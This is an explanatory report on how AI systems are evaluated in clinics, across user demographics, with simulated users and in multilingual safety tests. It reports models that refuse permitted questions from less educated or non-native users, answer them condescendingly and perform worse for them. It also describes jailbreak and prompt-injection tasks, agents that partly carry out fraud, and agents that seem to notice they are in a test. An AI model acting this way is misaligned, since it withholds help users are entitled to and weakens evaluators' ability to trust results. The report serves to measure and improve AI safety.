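The Kano study helps explain how notes can improve more than care does. Community health workers examined each patient, wrote a plan and then revised it after reading advice from a language model. An on-site doctor examined and treated the same patient, then judged both versions of the plan without being told which was which. The doctors found an error in 64% of the original plans. The rate was only about one percentage point lower for the revised plans, a difference that could be due to chance.

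Academic doctors from Kano also read the notes for 59 of the patients, chosen mainly because the on-site doctors had rated the original plan poorly or had rated the two versions very differently. The academics judged that AI had reduced the share of plans with errors by 16 percentage points. For the same patients, the on-site doctors judged that the reduction was four points, which could again be due to chance. The two groups disagreed mainly about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academics may have understood the long-term risks better, or the on-site doctors may have known which patients were unlikely to keep up a more demanding treatment. All these doctors worked in the same city, so recruiting local experts doesn't guarantee agreement on what good care is.

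Laboratory tests provided a check that didn't depend on anyone's opinion. About 11 in every 100 adults had symptoms and a blood test consistent with anaemia. The health workers' original plans would have missed ten of those 11. The revised plans ordered five more anaemia tests per 100 patients but missed almost exactly the same number of cases. The on-site doctors' plans also missed ten. Even so, the health workers reported that the AI had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits.

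AI has looked much better in studies that score answers. LUMS, a university in Pakistan, reports a randomised trial in which 58 doctors took a test of diagnostic reasoning using either GPT-4o or conventional resources. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) uses 5,609 clinical questions collected from 101 community health workers in Rwanda. AI models generally gave better answers than local clinicians and cost far less, although their answers were slightly worse in the local language. Questions from health workers are a better sample of what such workers need to know than exam questions are, but the study gave each model only one chance to answer, with no follow-up questions.

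| What the study measured | Place | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' diagnostic reasoning score | Pakistan | 43% | 71% |
| Visits with a treatment error, according to doctors reading the notes | Nairobi | 57% | 50% |
| Plans with any error, according to doctors who saw the patient | Kano | 64% | 63% |
| Patients whose treatment failed within 14 days (before adjustment) | Nairobi and Kiambu | 2.0% | 2.2% |

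The measured benefit is smaller in studies closer to patient care. The studies involved different people and tools, so the table doesn't show how much of a given improvement is lost between test and clinic. Most patients in primary care also recover whatever the clinician does, which leaves little room for AI to improve short-term outcomes. But a health ministry that had seen only the Pakistani and Rwandan results would probably expect too much from AI.

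### Deploying too early and waiting too long

Poor testing can lead a health service to deploy a tool that doesn't work locally or to withhold one that would help. Harm from a deployed tool is easier to notice, because a patient may complain or a colleague may report the mistake. When a service withholds a useful tool, the patients who would have benefited usually never find out.

An infant's visit to a Penda clinic shows how withholding an AI tool can lead to a missed diagnosis. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a clinical officer who thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. AI Consult prompted her to check his heart, and she heard a murmur that led a specialist to diagnose a heart defect. She said that on any other day the child would have gone home.

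Korom and colleagues also describe a young adult with chest pain who died after seeing a clinician in the group without AI. The tool was running in the background and produced several red alerts that the clinician couldn't see. Seeing the alerts might have helped the clinician save the patient, but roughly 40% of visits in that group ended with an unresolved red alert, so the clinician might still have ignored them.

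The right standard for a tool is the care that patients would otherwise get. Suppose a model gives correct advice for 85% of patients in American tests but only 70% in a rural district. Replacing a doctor who is right 90% of the time would harm 20 more patients in every 100. If the only alternative is a health worker who is right 40% of the time, following the model would help 30 more. The model's local performance is worse than its test score in both cases, but withholding it from the health worker would be a mistake. (All these figures are invented.)

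Poor existing care is a strong argument against waiting for perfect evidence, but it doesn't show that a particular tool will help. The Kano health workers made many mistakes that AI could have corrected, but its advice barely reduced them. They followed about a third of its recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctor's. A tool that sends patients for unnecessary tests can also use up money and staff time that a poor district could have spent on something more effective.

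For Penda, the evidence favours using AI Consult. Agweyu and colleagues' best estimate is five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a range of 13 fewer to one more. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year. If they all resembled those in the trial, the tool would prevent about 2,000 failures a year, with a range of 5,200 prevented to 400 caused. At four cents per patient, the model's fees would be about $16,000 a year. Software and training would add to the cost, but the possible gains are much larger than the possible losses.

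Rare harms are the main reason for caution. When Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts, they judged 42 to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. They attributed no serious harm in the trial to the tool, but detecting a modest change in deaths or hospital admissions would require more than 100,000 patients.

The case is weaker for clinics unlike Penda's, which are private and mostly urban, with digital records, regular audits and, in most cases, a laboratory and pharmacy on site. A rural public clinic might gain more because its care is worse, or less because it can't carry out the advice. The trial can't show which, and it doesn't settle the question for rich countries. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* quotes the team's warning that someone still needs to evaluate whether the findings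 apply where care is already good.

The Borgen Project, an anti-poverty charity, reports that the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million plan in January 2026 to bring AI tools to primary care workers across 1,000 clinics. The announcement came months before the Kenyan trial appeared in a journal, though the foundation had paid for the trial and may have known the results. Expanding this early could help many patients, but it could also spread a tool to places where nobody has checked that it works.

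Health services can do some of that checking without putting patients at risk. PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* (2025) announced a "silent" trial in Rwanda, in which the AI doesn't affect patients' care. Such a trial can show whether a model recommends drugs that a clinic doesn't have or misses diseases common in the area. Researchers need a trial in which staff can see the advice to find out whether they follow it and whether patients get better. A health service could introduce the tool at a few dozen randomly chosen clinics and compare their patients with those at clinics still waiting for it.

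## Tests that vary who the user is

Two people can ask a model the same question in the same language and get answers of different quality. Most tests can't detect this because all their requests come from educated people who write fluent English and say exactly what they want. The requests in GDPval, for example, come from professionals with an average of 14 years' experience.

An average score can hide poor results for a group of users even when the test includes them. Suppose a model answers correctly 93% of the time for nine-tenths of its users and 63% of the time for the remaining tenth. The overall rate is 90% (0.9 × 93 + 0.1 × 63), but people in the smaller group get a wrong answer 37% of the time, more than five times as often as everyone else.

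If the test left out the smaller group entirely, the score would be 93%, a coverage error of three points. A group that small has little effect on the average, even when the model performs badly for it. A developer could raise the average while making the model worse for that group, since scores of 95% for the majority and 55% for the rest would give an average of 91%.

Separate scores for each group would reveal the problem, but only if each group had enough people. In a test with 200 users, the smaller group would have 20 members, and its score of 63% would have a margin of error of about 21 points.

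### Adding a biography to a question

A tester can measure how much the user's identity matters by keeping the task the same and changing what the model knows about the person. The template in *ConsistencyAI* (2025) contains a user's age, sex, city, job and education, followed by a request for five facts about a topic. A tester can also rewrite the request in a dialect or in a learner's English, or recruit people from different groups to do the same task.

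*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, by putting a short biography before each multiple-choice question. The test used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. The models also answered every question without a biography for comparison.

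One biography describes a Harvard-educated neuroscientist from Boston. Another describes an astrophysicist from Mumbai who writes that her English is "not so perfect, yes?" The less educated users include a Texan who "didn't get much schoolin'" and a man from a Russian village who writes in broken English.

On TruthfulQA, all three models did significantly worse for the less educated and non-native users than with no biography. The SciQ results varied more between models. The table comes from an experiment with American and Iranian users, in which the biographies for each country differed only in education.

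| Biography | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| American, more educated | 95.4% | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| Iranian, more educated | 96.0% | 94.8% | 77.0% |
| American, less educated | 96.2% | 91.7% | 74.3% |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

Claude's accuracy fell by 26 points for the less educated Iranian, but by only four for the less educated American and one for the educated Iranian. Little education and a foreign background together therefore lowered its accuracy far more than either did alone. GPT-4's scores hardly changed. Llama did much worse with every biography, and worse for the educated American than for the less educated one, so it may have had trouble with biographies in general.

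Part of Claude's drop came from questions it didn't answer. Across both sets of questions, it refused 10.9% of the time for less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% with no biography and 3.0% for less educated Americans. In one case, Claude refused to tell a less educated foreign user which day of the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs on, but told other users. When the researchers read the refusals, they found condescending, patronizing or mocking language in 44% of Claude's replies to less educated users.

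Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that models may have learned prejudices from their training text. Human raters who knew little about a topic may also have rewarded answers that matched their own beliefs. Some of the replies look like role play. When asked how to beat inflation, Claude replied in broken English that people "in my village" don't worry about such things, as if it were the man in the biography. If role play is the cause, the user still gets no useful answer, but the developer has a different fault to fix.

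### Evidence from newer models

All three models had come out by April 2024. They were about two years old or older by February 2026, when MIT News' *Study* announced the findings and described the models as "leading AI models". Poole-Dayan and colleagues formally published the paper that March. Its figures are therefore poor evidence of how current versions of Claude or GPT treat less educated users.

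More recent work supports the finding about English proficiency, though the measured effect is smaller. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) tested 34 open-weight models. They took real requests for writing help and had a model translate the Chinese ones into several English versions. The versions varied in content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (mainly spelling and punctuation), each on a four-point scale. A model judge then scored the replies out of five.

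Replies scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher for each one-point rise in one aspect of fluency. At the top of that range, going from the lowest to the highest level would add about 0.4 points, compared with about 0.2 from making a model ten times larger.

Content and mechanics mattered most. Content means how fully the user develops the request, so a low score may partly reflect missing information, which would make the request harder to answer no matter who wrote it. But when the team compared pairs of requests with similar meanings, better content, vocabulary and mechanics still went with better replies, though better grammar did not.

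The study has other weaknesses. A model wrote the clumsy English, so it may not resemble what real learners write, and the judge's scores agreed only moderately with people's (a correlation of 0.55). Zhou and colleagues also scored only the first reply, though they point out that a user who gets a worse reply has to spend more time correcting it. The study suggests that many models still give somewhat worse help to less fluent writers, but it didn't test whether models refuse more of these writers' questions.

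### Is a stated biography too artificial?

Few people describe their schooling and home village before asking a science question. A model may take such an introduction as a request to tailor the answer, which would exaggerate the effect of the user's background.

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) tested this objection by giving seven models the same information about users in six different ways. The tasks included medical and legal advice, and the users differed in age, gender or race. The team looked for significant differences between groups in 24 combinations of task and characteristic.

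| How the model learned about the user | Combinations with significant differences |
|---|---|
| The user stated the characteristic | 20 of 24 |
| The model saw a real person's earlier conversation | 9 of 24 |
| The system prompt (standing instructions to the model) gave a name | 1 of 24 |

For example, models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher for older users, but only when the prompt stated their age.

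The choice of cue can even reverse a result. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and two small open models on medical, salary and legal questions. Names and earlier conversations usually produced little or no average difference between the answers for Black and white Americans, while dialect and stated race often did. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some cues made the answers more favourable for Black users and others made them less favourable.

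These studies give good reason to doubt that a real Iranian with little schooling would have seen a 26-point drop, but they don't settle the question, because neither study varied education or country of origin. Some products also give models much the same information as a biography. Poole-Dayan and colleagues point to ChatGPT's memory feature, which stores details about users and uses them in later conversations.

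Dialect and imperfect English are more natural cues, because people reveal them by writing. But rewritten questions still show only how a model responds to a particular text. A tester has to recruit people to find out how well they can use the model.

### Simulated customers and real ones

Tests of conversational agents usually save money by having a second model play the user. That model may represent some people better than others. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) made the general point that models resemble people from rich Western societies more than they resemble others.

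Newer models show a similar pattern. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compares the judgements of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with those of people around the world. The average correlations within societies were 0.86 to 0.91 in the West and 0.76 to 0.79 in Africa.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with real ones on 18 shopping tasks from τ-Bench, the predecessor of the customer service benchmark that other researchers adapted into Thai and Japanese. In one task, a customer wants to exchange a skateboard for a shorter bamboo one. GPT-4o was the agent throughout and also played the simulated customers.

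The real customers lived in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and all described themselves as at least proficient in English. The Americans were either white speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), in three age groups. The participants from other countries were all aged 18 to 34. Each of the nine groups had about 40 people, except the AAVE speakers aged 55 and over, a group of 22. Everyone attempted four tasks.

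The team sorted the tasks into six levels of difficulty by how often the agent had succeeded with simulated customers. For each level, they took the absolute difference between the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers. They averaged these differences, giving more weight to levels with more attempts by real customers. The table shows this average as the simulation error.

| Customers aged 18–34 | Simulation error, in points | Agent's success rate |
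|---|---|---|
| Americans, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenyans | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigerians | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| Indians | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| Americans, AAVE | 18.9 | 41.0% |

The agent succeeded 50.0% of the time with simulated customers and 45.2% of the time with real Americans of all ages. These averages are close only because large errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with real Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with real Americans.

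The way the team chose tasks explains part of this error. They ran each task only five times to measure its difficulty. An agent that succeeds on a task 15% of the time has a 44% chance of failing all five runs, so some of the "impossible" tasks would probably have looked easier in a second simulation too. This doesn't explain the differences between groups, because every group attempted tasks from the same set.

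Differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance, but the difference between the two American groups was clearer. Across all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the gap remained after the team adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. A test that added Kenyans and Nigerians but treated Americans as one group would have missed the largest gap in the study.

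Dialect may not be the cause. One group was entirely white and the other entirely Black, so the study can't separate dialect from other differences between them. The team also didn't check how much AAVE the participants used in their messages.

Real and simulated conversations also failed for different reasons. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the user alone for 62% of the failures with real people, compared with 40% in the simulations. Real customers more often misunderstood the task or followed only part of the instructions. A developer who relied on simulations might concentrate on the agent's mistakes and neglect ways to help confused customers.

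Simulated customers were also too polite, using words such as "please" and "thank you" in 39% of their messages, compared with 20% for real people. Telling them to be less polite reduced the simulation error for AAVE speakers, Indians and Kenyans but raised it slightly for Nigerians and speakers of Standard American English. A more detailed description of the user doesn't reliably make a simulation more accurate either. Giving simulated customers a local name and city reduced the error for India by 7.9 points but increased it for Kenya by 8.6.

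Results also depend on which model plays the customer. Across all 115 shopping tasks, the same agent scored 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A tester could mistake this nine-point difference for an improvement in the agent.

Seshadri and colleagues tested only one agent, which was more than a year old, so the exact gaps may not apply to current agents. But simulated customers remain a problem in newer work. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a request for a YouTube channel package, including a logo and a banner. A simulated user gave similar approval to an agent that delivered files and to one that supplied only prompts, a difference a real customer would probably have noticed.

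### Who took part in a persuasion study

The results of studies that use real people also depend on which people they recruit. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, studied 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most conversations, a model or a human tried to change the person's mind about a policy. AI shifted opinions 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had prepared and could win cash prizes.

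The participants almost certainly lived in the United Kingdom, although the main text describes those being persuaded only as adults fluent in English, recruited through the survey platform Prolific. They discussed ten UK policies and were paid in pounds. The members of the public who tried to persuade them were a UK-representative sample, and the professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm.

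The paper's conclusions are broader. Its abstract mentions that the canvassers' firm was British, but concludes that "frontier AI systems out-persuade expert humans in text-based conversation", without limiting this to one country. The introduction cites political campaigning on WhatsApp in India and Brazil as one reason the question matters. The limitations section notes that participants had chosen to take online surveys and were talking to strangers, but not that the study used one language and one country's politics.

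Hackenburg and colleagues checked for differences within their sample. AI had a significant advantage in 45 of the 49 subgroups they examined, including demographic, political and psychological ones. The result therefore probably applies to many kinds of British people who take online surveys.

AI's persuasive advantage could plausibly hold elsewhere too, because it seems to depend on how much AI can write and how quickly. AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the study's conditions with more claims tended to be more persuasive. When limited to human speed and message length, AI did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. A model that can write quickly in Hindi might have the same advantage over an Indian campaigner.

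But the AI's messages averaged 294 words, and someone who reads slowly, or in a second language, might take in much less of them. The model might also know fewer facts about a state election in Bihar than about British policy. Hackenburg and colleagues could test both possibilities by repeating the experiment in Bihar, with local issues, local campaigners and voters who don't normally take online surveys.

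## Safety tests in ten languages

A model's safety margin is the difference between the highest rate of harmful help its developer would accept and the rate at which the model gives it. If a developer would accept harmful help on 2% of dangerous requests, and English tests find it on 0.9%, the margin is 1.1 percentage points, at least for people who write in English.

Developers often describe risk in words instead of numbers. In its safety report for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from alignment failures as "low", having previously called it "very low".

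How often a model gives harmful help depends on its safeguards and its ability:

harmful help = share of dangerous requests the model agrees to × share of those answers that are usable

The table uses invented figures for three languages and the same 2% limit.

| Language (invented) | Requests agreed to | Usable answers | Harmful help | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1% | 90% | 0.9% | 1.1 points |
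| Language A, which the model knows well | 4% | 90% | 3.6% | −1.6 points |
| Language B, which it knows badly | 4% | 15% | 0.6% | 1.4 points |

A developer that tested only in English would overstate the margin in language A, where the model is already over the limit. It would slightly understate the margin in language B, where the safeguards are just as weak but the answers are mostly useless. But if the next model gave usable answers 80% of the time in language B, harmful help would rise to 3.2% with the same safeguards.

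### Up to 699 prompts per language

Several governments have AI safety institutes that test models together. Their network dates from 2024 and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to UK AISI (2026), the British member. For its second joint exercise on languages, participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK tested two open models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for "Model A" and "Model B" but does not identify which model is which.

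The prompts covered five kinds of harm: privacy violations, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property violations and jailbreaking, which means trying to get a model to break its rules. Some prompts were harmless. The teams translated them into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Swahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu, a language of southern India. They produced over 6,000 translated prompts in total, but no language had more than 699, and Cantonese and Farsi had only 148 and 248.

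People who knew each language marked an answer as acceptable if it was relevant and didn't enable or encourage harm. On average, 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's were acceptable. In every language, the rate was above 80% for Model A and above 60% for Model B, and within about 10 to 15 points of the English rate. So the choice of model affected the rate about as much as the choice of language.

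Both models generally did best on prompts about intellectual property and worst on jailbreaks, especially outside English. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. Japan's institute also ran these prompts itself. Attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, and attacks on the other succeeded 33% of the time in Japanese and 23% in English.

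The French results show how an average can hide such differences. The overall acceptability rate in French was within about one point of the English rate for both models. But both models did 8 to 10 points worse in French than in English on jailbreaking, and 6 to 8 points better on a small set of questions about private information.

English also scored surprisingly low on privacy, about 8 points below the best other language for Model A and 14 points for Model B. In many of these English answers, the model gave a warning and then some help anyway. But comparing English with the best of several other languages exaggerates the gap, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly due to luck. With 148 privacy prompts, a score of 85% has a margin of error of about six points either way.

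### Acceptable answers that aren't safe

Some answers passed because the model hadn't understood the question. Canada's graders reported that many of the Telugu answers they marked harmless had nothing to do with the prompt. As with the answers in language B, a model that writes nonsense about a crime today may write clear instructions after more training.

Other answers weren't in the language of the test. One model answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English. In one set of Japanese tests, 62% of certain models' answers were in English, and one model answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English. The exercise shows how the models responded to prompts in these languages, but it gives less evidence about harmful text written in them.

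Translation also changed some of the prompts. One English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used *menyalin*, which means "copy". A model that agreed to the Malay request might still have refused the English one. Another prompt tested respect for copyright with T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. The Cantonese grader judged answers for immigrants from Hong Kong living in Canada, so the request was legal for them.

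Vij and colleagues examined cases where an English answer and its equivalent in another language received different verdicts. In over 80% of them, the answers themselves differed, so inconsistent grading was not the main cause. But a clumsy translation can also produce a different answer, so this doesn't show that safeguards caused the difference.

### Half of the failures missed

A language model also graded every answer. Vij and colleagues give its rate of disagreement with the human graders.

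| Language | Judge and people disagreed |
|---|---|
| English, Cantonese, Kiswahili and Malay | 5% or less |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

These rates alone are weak evidence about safety, because some disagreements matter more than others. The French graders and the judge disagreed in only 3% of cases about whether an answer was acceptable. They disagreed more often about whether it was a refusal, which matters less if the answer is safe either way.

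The Japanese results for 400 prompts about crime, privacy and intellectual property are more worrying.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people rejected | 81 (20.3%) | 30 (7.5%) |
| Answers that the judge rejected | 41 (10.3%) | 11 (2.8%) |
| Rejected by people but accepted by the judge | 40 | 19 |
| Agreement on whether answers were acceptable | 90% | 95% |

The judge agreed with people at least 90% of the time but missed about half of the first model's failures and almost two-thirds of the second's. Agreement was still high because most answers were acceptable, and those were easy to agree on. If the developer's limit were a 15% failure rate, the judge would place the first model almost five points below the limit, while the human graders would place it more than five points above.

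The judge never rejected an answer that people had accepted, so its rejections could be a useful first screen. But the Japanese graders could see its verdicts, which may have influenced their own. The third exercise kept the judges' verdicts on a separate sheet for this reason.

The judge most often went wrong when an answer began with a warning and then gave harmful help. It could also be too strict. One prompt asked for a ballad about a gunslinger who defends his town with illegal ammunition. The judge accepted the English version, whose hero was named Caleb, and rejected a similar Farsi version whose hero had an Afghan name. One pair of answers can't prove bias, but a developer would need to check for it before using the same judge in both languages.

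The human grades are also uncertain. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed and sometimes changed their minds when they saw an answer again. Farsi and Telugu each had only one grader.

### Fraud and leaked secrets

The network's third exercise tested agents in English and eight other languages, adding Hindi and dropping Cantonese and Malay. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 156 tasks per language, about half on fraud and half on leaks of sensitive information. The agents used simulated tools, such as email and banking. The exercise used two unnamed models, a large closed one (Model A) and a smaller open one (Model B).

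The tasks were of three types, each with its own rules for passing:

- In 93 tasks, the user asked for something harmful. The agent passed only if it refused outright.
- In 38, the user made an ordinary request, but a file or web page contained instructions from an attacker. The agent had to do the user's task and not the attacker's.
- In 25, the user made an ordinary request that needed care, such as posting a set of messages when one contained a password. The agent had to finish the job safely or ask a question.

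The table gives the share of tasks passed. The English, Farsi, Japanese and Mandarin figures are calculated from results for smaller groups of tasks.

| Language | Model A, fraud | Model A, leaks | Model B, fraud | Model B, leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52% | 62% | 40% | 9% |
| French | 44% | 57% | 45% | 24% |
| Japanese | 48% | 56% | 30% | 20% |
| Kiswahili | 49% | 52% | 16% | 24% |
| Hindi | 44% | 52% | 27% | 25% |
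| Farsi | 35% | 60% | 25% | 17% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 32% | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Korean | 34% | 45% | 22% | 18% |

Telugu had the lowest overall rates, about 33% for Model A and 14% for Model B. Model A did best in English on both risks, but Model B did worse on leaks in English than in any other language in the table.

Each figure comes from a single run of fewer than 80 tasks, so many of these differences could be due to chance. A score of 50% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. Model A's drop of around 24 points from English to Telugu is less likely to be due to chance.

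Even a clear difference in scores between languages may not reflect a difference in safety. An agent failed a task if it leaked a password, but also if it tried to help with an ordinary request and couldn't work the tools. Model B passed 48% of the ordinary requests that needed care in Mandarin but only 12% in English, where it often stopped midway or couldn't use a tool. Its poor English score on leaks therefore came partly from its trouble completing tasks.

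The Farsi results show the opposite effect. Both agents, especially Model B, did better in Farsi than in English when the user's request was ordinary, even if an attacker had planted instructions. The Canadian team also saw many more tool failures in Farsi, and concluded that the agents were worse at following the attacker's instructions, not better at recognising them. When the agents went along with harmful requests, they often finished the task in English but only part of it in Farsi. The team expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in it.

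Telugu shows a similar pattern. Model A carried out part of a harmful activity in 36% of the Telugu fraud tasks, compared with 14% in English. For Model B, the figures were 22% and 6%. The pass rate treats partial and complete fraud as equally bad, which makes sense for judging the agent's intentions but is less useful for estimating how much a victim would lose.

### What was hard to grade

The participants often disagreed about what a safe agent should have done. Graders had to decide, for example, whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Some agents began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. Human graders usually counted this as a failure because the agent had started, while some model judges let it pass because the agent hadn't finished.

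Thirteen of the fraud tasks had an attacker's instructions planted in them. Model A passed all 13 in Kiswahili, four in English, three in Japanese and one in Mandarin. Different translations or different graders seem at least as likely to explain this variation as real differences in the agent's behaviour between languages.

Disagreement between judges and people was higher than in the second exercise, ranging from 15% to 36% for the better of two judges and from 23% to 41% for the other. It was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The report's chapters on Hindi and Mandarin give some rates above these ranges, so the teams may not all have counted disagreements the same way.

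Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. Japan's institute compared human grades with a judge's on Model A's English tasks.

| Type of task, in English | Passed, according to people | Passed, according to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 49% | 66% |
| Ordinary request with an attacker's instructions | 66% | 26% |
| Ordinary request that needs care | 68% | 68% |
| All 156 tasks | 56% | 56% |

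The judge was far too lenient about harmful requests and far too strict about planted instructions, but a developer that looked only at the bottom row would think it was perfect, because the overall rates are identical (88 tasks each). France's institute argues for separate pass rates for each type of task, since a pass means something different in each. South Korea's institute recommends a separate refusal rate.

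Some agents also appeared to notice that they were in a test. One agent, asked to create a false identity, did so but added that people should use "such simulations responsibly". Graders saw at least two such cases for Model A in English and five for Model B. A realistic set of tools might have produced more or fewer refusals.

### Results from newer models

The models in these exercises are old. Gemma 2 and Mistral Large both came out in 2024, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) described the tests in February 2025, about four months before the fuller report first appeared. The report on the agent results is dated 2026, but they were first published in July 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*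 (2025). Both sets of results are therefore better evidence of how safety tests can go wrong than of how safe current models are.

Newer results suggest that the gap between major languages can be very small. In 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview with harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The model gave harmless answers 97.84% of the time, with little difference between languages. This is good evidence that safeguards can transfer, including to Hindi, which has around 600 million speakers. But the test didn't include Kiswahili, Telugu or Farsi.

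The type of harm mattered much more than the language. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, gave harmless answers 99.27% of the time, so Mythos Preview failed about three times as often. Almost all of the difference came from requests about illegal and controlled substances, where Mythos Preview failed more than 25% of the time and Opus 4.6 less than 5%. Without that category, the two models would have scored about the same.

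Claude's manner still varies with language. The Decoder reports Anthropic's finding that Claude is warmest in Hindi and Arabic, while in English and Russian it more often questions the user's assumptions. The study examined the values Claude expresses, not harmful requests, but it gives a reason to check whether Claude is as likely to correct a dangerous misunderstanding in Hindi as in English.

### How much a perfect score proves

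As models improve, more tests will end with no failures. A model with a perfect score can still have a failure rate above zero, and the fewer prompts the test used, the higher that rate could be.

If a model fails a share *p* of the time, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest plausible failure rate, with 95% confidence, is the one that would make a perfect score only 5% likely:

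(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

When a large number of prompts, *n*, produces no failures, the 95% upper limit on the true failure rate is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A developer with no failures in 3,000 English prompts can say that the true rate is probably below 0.1%. With 120 prompts in one language and one category of harm, the limit is 2.5%. If people sent a million such requests in each language, the two perfect scores would be consistent with up to 1,000 harmful answers in English and 25,000 in the other language.

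A small test can easily miss a real problem. A model that fails 1% of the time has a 30% chance of passing all 120 prompts, but almost no chance of passing all 3,000.

The second joint exercise found many failures, so the rule doesn't apply to its results. But its design determines the most a perfect score could have proved.

| Category of harm | Prompts per language | Limit on the failure rate after no failures |
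|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | 251 | 1.2% |
| Privacy | 148 | 2.0% |
| Violent crime, non-violent crime or intellectual property (each) | 100 | 3.0% |

The institutes would have needed 150,000 prompts to bring the limit down to 0.1% for five categories in ten languages, with 3,000 prompts for each of the 50 combinations. If grading each answer took two minutes, an invented figure, grading one model would take 5,000 hours.

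Combining the results from 25 languages would take only 120 prompts in each to reach 3,000, but the 0.1% limit would then apply to the average across the languages. One of them could still have a failure rate of 2.5%. The 25 versions of a prompt also aren't fully independent, because a model that refuses it in French will probably refuse it in Spanish.

Testing many groups also makes it likely that some will get perfect scores by luck. Suppose a model fails 2.5% of the time in each of 50 combinations of language and harm, and the developer tests each combination with 120 prompts. Two or three combinations would still probably show no failures.

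The rule also assumes that the grader detects every failure. If it detects only a share *d* of failures, the limit becomes 3/(*n* × *d*). The judge in the Japanese tests detected 41 of the first model's 81 failures and 11 of the second's 30. At those rates, a perfect score on 120 prompts would only show that the failure rate was below about 4.9% or 6.8%, instead of 2.5%.

### Prompts that nobody would write

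Even with a perfect grader, the limit applies only to requests like those in the test. It is calculated as if the prompts were a random sample of what people ask in Telugu, but they were translated from an English test.

The Farsi prompts, for example, were formal, but people might write to a chatbot in informal Farsi, which is very different. Telugu speakers often mix in words in Latin or Hindi script. Some prompts were about pupils at Japanese schools, a topic few people in Hyderabad would ask about.

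Suppose that 70% of the harmful requests in a language resemble the translated prompts, and that the model fails on 0.1% of them. The other 30% concern local matters, such as a fraud that uses a regional payment system, and the model fails on 10% of those. The model would have an 89% chance of a perfect score on 120 translated prompts, and after a perfect score the developer would report an upper limit of 2.5% on the failure rate. The true rate would be 0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 10%, or about 3.1%. With 3,000 translated prompts, the developer would expect about three failures and would estimate a rate close to 0.1%, which is more precise than the 2.5% limit but much further from the true rate.

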